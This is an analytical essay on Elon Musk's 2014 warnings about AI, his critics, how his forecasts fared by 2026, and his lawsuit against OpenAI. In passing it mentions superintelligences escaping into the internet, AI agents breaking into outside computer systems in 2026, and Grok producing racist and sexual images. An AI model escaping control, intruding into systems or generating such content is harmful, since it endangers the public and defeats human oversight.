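Musk did not say how AI would threaten anyone, and Fox News' *Elon Musk says we are summoning the demon with artificial intelligence* remarked that he seemed to be theorising out loud. "Biggest existential threat" is a ranking, so someone who put the risk from AI at 1% could agree with it if they thought every other threat to humanity's survival was smaller.

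The call for regulation was the most important new element, because it was the first remedy he had offered in public beyond being careful. He put it tentatively, but Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, dropped the "maybe" and reported that Musk "called for an international regulatory framework". Musk did not say what a regulator should do, such as license laboratories, inspect them or forbid some kinds of research. At MIT he described himself as "increasingly inclined" towards regulation, which suggests that he had not held the view for long and was probably not about to call for it on CNBC when Kelly Evans interrupted him at "we need to –".

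### The message on Edge.org

Musk's most alarming statement of the year appeared in November on Edge.org, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes essays by scientists and invites others to reply. On 14 November, Brockman published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that the fear of AI was misplaced. News reports about Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings had prompted Lanier to speak, and Brockman's introduction cites a report that CNBC published four days after the June interview.

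A reply under Musk's name appeared below the essay and soon vanished, but a Reddit user had saved a picture of it. Musk wrote that AI was improving at "a pace close to exponential", and that anyone without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast this was. He put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most", and said he was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand. He thought the leading companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". They believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet, but he wrote that this "remains to be seen".

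Two versions of the text are in circulation. The shorter one appears in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong post written within a day or so, and refers to progress in "artificial intelligence (I'm not referring to narrow AI)". Narrow AI is software that does only one kind of task. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* gives a longer version, which uses "artificial general intelligence" instead and adds a sentence in which Musk says that he is "normally super pro technology" and had never raised the issue "until recent months". It is unclear why the versions differ, but the difference matters little because the forecast is the same in both.

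Some readers on LessWrong doubted that Musk wrote the comment. One guessed that a crank had emailed Edge under his name, partly because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for him. But Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote it, according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, and said he had meant it as an email to Brockman, not for publication. SlashGear reports the same explanation and traces it to the news site Mashable. Business Insider had written that Musk posted the comment himself, but that was an early story, and the account from his own office is more believable. Brockman had asked for comments that he hoped to publish, so he could easily have mistaken a private reply for a contribution. Edge now lists eighteen people who responded to Lanier, and Musk is not among them.

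The spokesperson also told Mashable that Musk would soon publish a longer piece about AI, according to Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern* (2014). He seems never to have done so. Emerj's catalogue of his statements up to 2017 contains tweets, interviews and talks but no such piece.

Musk was more alarmed in the message, which he didn't expect the public to read, than he was on stage. That is good evidence that he meant what he said on stage, because if he had been exaggerating for attention, he would presumably have been calmer in private.

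The message is much weaker as evidence about AI. In June he had said he bought shares to keep an eye on the technology, and here he was reporting what he thought he had seen. But he cited no system or result that anyone could check, and he had stopped being a DeepMind shareholder ten months earlier. The five and ten years in his forecast end in November 2019 and November 2024, but "something seriously dangerous" is vague. The LessWrong post pointed out that it covers everything from a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, to the end of the world.

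Musk now expected danger much sooner than the people he was learning from. That same week, MIRI published a defence of Bostrom in reply to other comments on Lanier's essay. MIRI rejected the idea that AI progress was exponential, arguing that most parts of the field had no good measure of progress to plot. It cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom and MIRI's writer expected it later than that, but they wanted safety work to start at once because they thought the work would take several decades. Musk's outer limit was 2024, when the typical expert saw only a 10% chance of human-level AI, though a narrower system could also do something dangerous.

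### What changed after June

| Statement | Danger | Mechanism | Likelihood | Date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 17 June | "Scary outcomes", as in *The Terminator* | None, except that builders may not expect it | "Potentially" | None | Be careful |
| Tweets, 2–3 August | Worse than nuclear weapons; people give way to superintelligence | None, but he recommends Bostrom's book | "Potentially"; "increasingly probable" | None | Be "super careful" |
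| Summit, 8 October | A machine gets rid of humanity | Harmful utility function and recursive self-improvement | No figure | None, but progress is faster than people realise | None |
| MIT, 24 October | "Biggest existential threat" | People wrongly think they can control it | No figure; "probably" the biggest threat | None | Perhaps national and international oversight |
| Edge.org, November | "Something seriously dangerous"; superintelligences may escape into the internet | Companies' safeguards may fail | No figure | Five years, "10 years at most" | None |

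Three of these changes were substantive. Musk described a mechanism in early October, called for oversight later that month, and gave a date in November. Each gave other people something to examine or dispute, which his CNBC remarks had not. His references to nuclear weapons, the demon and the puppy dog mostly changed the tone, showing how worried he was without giving listeners any more reason to agree.

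He never combined his warnings into a single argument. He offered no remedy for the danger in his spam machine example, didn't say how the oversight he called for would work, and gave a date only in a private message. He also never gave a probability, so it's impossible to tell whether he thought disaster was more likely in November than in June.

His beliefs may have changed less than his statements. He had known of the danger since his lunch with Demis Hassabis in 2012, long before he read Bostrom, and CNBC had given him little chance to explain it. But he used Bostrom's technical vocabulary at the summit, and his recommendation of the book in August suggests that it at least gave him a better way to explain his fear.

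### January 2015

In January 2015, Musk joined a much milder appeal. The Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts non-profit whose advisory board included him and Hawking, drafted an open letter on AI research, showed it to researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico, and published it on 12 January. The four-paragraph letter said that AI could bring great benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and called for research into making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. A twelve-page document set out what to study, including how to check that a system does what its designers intended and how to correct it if it doesn't.

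The founders of DeepMind and Vicarious also signed the letter, as did leading academics, some of whom thought the press had exaggerated the dangers. They could agree on it because they could think the research was worth doing without accepting Musk's dates or his view that AI was the biggest threat to humanity.

The institute announced on 15 January that Musk was also giving $10 million for projects on AI safety. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) also records the donation. On CNBC he had answered "I don't know" when Evans asked what he could do about the dangers. The gift was twice what he had invested in DeepMind and, unlike that investment, gave him no shares he could sell.

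## How have the 2014 warnings held up?

Most of Musk's critics in 2014 and 2015 thought that nobody would build a machine smarter than people for a very long time. Few argued that such a machine would be safe. It is now possible to check how accurate their forecast about timing has been so far.

### Nearer problems

Roger McNamee, a co-founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, thought Musk was worrying about the wrong thing. He told CNBC that the National Security Agency was watching everybody, and that the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on fighter planes that couldn't fly and starting wars it couldn't win. Compared with these problems, he said, "worrying about AI is irrelevant". He added that people might well ruin the earth long before anyone got AI to work.

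It is not certain which of Musk's warnings McNamee was answering. The Christian Science Monitor quoted him on 27 October 2014, three days after Musk's "demon" speech, but put his reply directly after Musk's June remarks and gave it no date. He was more likely answering the June remarks, because he was also speaking to CNBC and didn't mention demons or regulation in the quoted passage.

An objection about priorities holds only if worrying about AI takes something away from other problems, and the worry took very little. The $10 million Musk gave to safety research in January 2015 was less than a ten-thousandth of what McNamee thought the government was spending on fighter planes. AI now works and the earth is not yet beyond repair, so McNamee also seems to have got the order of events wrong.

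### "Most likely, centuries"

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, knew far more than McNamee or Musk about building intelligent machines. A few days before Musk's message to Edge.org, he told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He said that if researchers were "spectacularly lucky", they would have AI with the intentions of a lizard within thirty years.

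The recent advances came from deep learning, in which a program picks up patterns from many examples. Brooks said that such a program could tell whether a picture showed a cat but had no idea what a cat was, and no goals of its own. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It circles over a dirty patch until it is clean, yet it doesn't know that people exist. He also didn't expect faster computers to close the gap. Aeroplanes had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that took a mathematical understanding of stalling as well as computing power.

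Brooks weakened his own forecast by citing a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which applies to his own estimate of centuries as much as to Musk's estimate of five years.

Brooks was also attacking a danger that Musk had mostly not described. He wrote about AI that is "intentionally evil to us", but the machine in Musk's spam example has no ill will toward anyone. Brooks answered that kind of example too, saying that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, addressed this argument in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He gave the same answer as Bostrom, that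 understanding the harm would not make the machine care about it.

Andrew Ng had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either problem might arise in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on the AI problem now, and he worried more about jobs. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Translation programs had read more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

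Russell replied that when to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Mars was a poor comparison, because nobody was trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

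That answers only half of Ng's point. Engineers have some idea how to deflect an asteroid, but Ng was saying he had no idea what useful work on evil AI would look like. The research agenda that came with the January 2015 open letter was a better reply because it listed problems that people could start on.

Jaron Lanier, whose essay prompted Musk's message, made an argument that didn't depend on dates. He imagined swarms of cheap drones that kill people, and asked if it would matter whether terrorists or an AI controlled them. He thought the danger lay in the drone, the "actuator" that acts on the physical world, so society should control drones and stop worrying about algorithms. This is sensible advice about drones, but it is less helpful with a program on the internet, which could use any machine it can reach, so there is no single device to restrict.

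Not all AI researchers agreed with Brooks and Ng. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, listed ten living researchers who took the danger seriously or expected machines to overtake people fairly soon. It also cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. One of the ten was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Musk may have got his short timescale from people like Legg. He cited his exposure to DeepMind in the Edge.org message, and his outer limit of 2024 is close to Legg's date.

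### Claims that cannot resolve, and one that can

Musk gave no date or test for his claim on CNBC that AI had "potentially a dangerous outcome". A catastrophe would confirm the claim, but nothing could disprove it, so he deserves little credit for it as a forecast. His August tweet about nuclear weapons has the same problem. His ranking of AI as probably the "biggest existential threat" can't be tested either, because nobody can measure the threats he was comparing.

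His October claim that AI was advancing "much faster than almost anyone realises" is easier to check, because the critics wrote down what they expected. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This far exceeds what Brooks and Ng led readers to expect, and it is hard to reconcile with the prediction of lizard-level AI by 2044. Ng was partly right about algorithms, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. But these models still use deep learning on enormous amounts of text, and they now translate fluently between English and Chinese.

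Brooks did better on robots. He had said that a dangerous AI would need dexterous hands. In November 2026, Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of AI research, still listed embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) among its open grand challenges.

So Musk was right that most people, including many experts, underestimated the pace, but he tended to overestimate it when he gave numbers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 email in which he wrote that the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. That estimate isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. Still, Ilya Sutskever described 2016 better when he replied the same morning that the field lacked key ideas and was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

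### The five-to-ten-year forecast

Musk's message to Edge.org is the only one of the 2014 warnings with a deadline. IBTimes reported that his spokespeople confirmed the message was his. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. Those periods ended in November 2019 and November 2024.

On a strict reading, "seriously dangerous" means danger on the scale of the digital superintelligences escaping into the internet that Musk discussed later in the message, and the forecast was wrong. No superintelligence existed by either date, and no AI system had caused a catastrophe or escaped from human control in a way that threatened large numbers of people.

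The forecast came true within five years if any serious harm from AI counts, but this loose reading makes the forecast almost worthless. Russell wrote in 2019 that social-media algorithms had learned to get more clicks by manipulating what people want, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". Yet trading programs had already done something loosely "dangerous" when they helped cause the flash crash of 2010. The loose reading also goes against Musk's own text. In the version that *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves, he said he was not referring to narrow AI, which includes the algorithms that choose posts for a news feed.

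Musk's defenders could point out that he wrote about a *risk* arising within ten years, and a risk can be real even if nothing goes wrong. This is the kindest interpretation, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the most worried people in the industry, seems to have thought in early 2026 that the worst danger was still some way off. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes an essay in which he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than it had been three years earlier, which suggests he didn't think that danger had arrived yet.

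In July 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, twenty months after the latest date Musk had given. That was too late to count as a correct prediction, but it was roughly the kind of event he had warned about, which suggests that his worry was sounder than his timing. Sceptics who gave their own dates have not done well either. Byron Reese, writing in *Entrepreneur* about the same message, thought the kind of AI people see in films was a century or more away.

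### *The Terminator* in court

Musk has often said that he warned about AI early. In April 2023 he agreed with a software developer that AI would hit people "like an asteroid", and said he had used his only one-to-one meeting with President Obama to push for regulation, according to Fortune (2023). He repeated the Obama story under oath three years later, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking its founding promise to remain a non-profit.

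Musk began testifying in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted an outcome like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. Asked what he meant by a *Terminator* outcome, he replied, "In the movie it's not a good situation", which was no clearer than what he had told CNBC twelve years before. He was much more definite about timing, saying he expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

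Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers soon said, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. She also barred Russell, whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness, from discussing extinction or catastrophe. "There are risks, sure," she told the lawyers, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Russell could still tell the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis.

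The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that he said he would appeal.

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the development of more powerful AI. *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed him, and *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) takes its headline from Musk's endorsement. Musk also reposted his 2014 tweet about AI and nuclear weapons with the words "Twelve years ago", according to *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The tweet shows that he gave his warning early, but it includes no date or test by which to judge whether he was right. He did not repost his forecast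 that had a deadline, which he had never wanted made public.

### Did he contradict himself?

In June 2014 Musk was buying shares in AI companies to keep an eye on them. Eighteen months later he co-founded OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, contrasted Musk's line about summoning the demon with his founding of xAI nine years later. Gonzalez Rogers made the same point in court, calling it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field "despite these risks". This history bears on whether Musk meant the warnings, but it doesn't make them false, since someone can be right about a danger and still add to it.

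Musk answers that somebody was going to build the technology anyway, and that a safer competitor was better than none. Altman made this case to him in a May 2015 email, saying it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". In court he said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

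Whether a new laboratory reduces the overall risk depends on how much more careful it is than the leader and how much competition makes both hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading laboratory has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if left alone. A new laboratory has a 10% chance of causing one, and a one in four chance of getting there first. The overall risk falls to 17.5%, so it was right to start. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry and raises each one's risk by a fifth, to 24% and 12%, the overall risk is 21%, which is worse than leaving the first laboratory alone. With these figures, the newcomer does more harm than good if competition raises the risks by more than about 14%. If the newcomer is no more careful than the leader, it doesn't reduce the risk at all, and any extra hurry increases it.

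The emails suggest that in 2015 and 2016 Musk believed his own argument. He wrote privately that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if the company won. According to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), he also put about $38 million into OpenAI as a non-profit.

The same emails contain evidence of the hurry. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and he asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February Musk wanted to go higher. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that making AI open to all might "increase the risk to the world". Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open later on, and Musk replied "Yup". Russell, Musk's own expert witness,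 testified in 2026 that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested a less flattering motive. In Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, his questions seem meant to show that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk admitted that he initially sought a majority stake in OpenAI and four of its seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his control. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman was a defendant and had reason to make Musk look bad. But a desire for control is consistent with either motive, because a man who trusts only himself with a dangerous technology will also try to run the company.

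xAI is harder to defend than OpenAI. By 2023 Google had strong rivals, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the world no longer needed Musk to provide a counterpoint. That spring, while planning the new company, he had also signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He told the jury that the people building AGI should be free of the need to make money, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. In October 2024, just before his ten-year limit ran out, he was still warning that AI could go bad, and xAI had already raised $6 billion that year, Fortune (2024) reported.

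His argument also requires xAI to be safer than its competitors, and Grok's record suggests otherwise. Axios reported that the chatbot had posted racist messages and produced explicit images of children and nonconsensual sexual images of adults. Amodei wrote that some AI companies showed "a disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children in today's models", which Futurism read as a criticism of Grok. He doubted that such companies would deal with the greater danger of AI acting on its own. Amodei is a competitor, but his reasoning is sound, because blocking illegal images is much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

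In court, Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist, which doesn't address what Grok had produced. Savitt also asked whether Musk knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a company's description of a model's limits and safety tests. Musk asked, "Why would it be a card?", though xAI calls its own versions "model cards".
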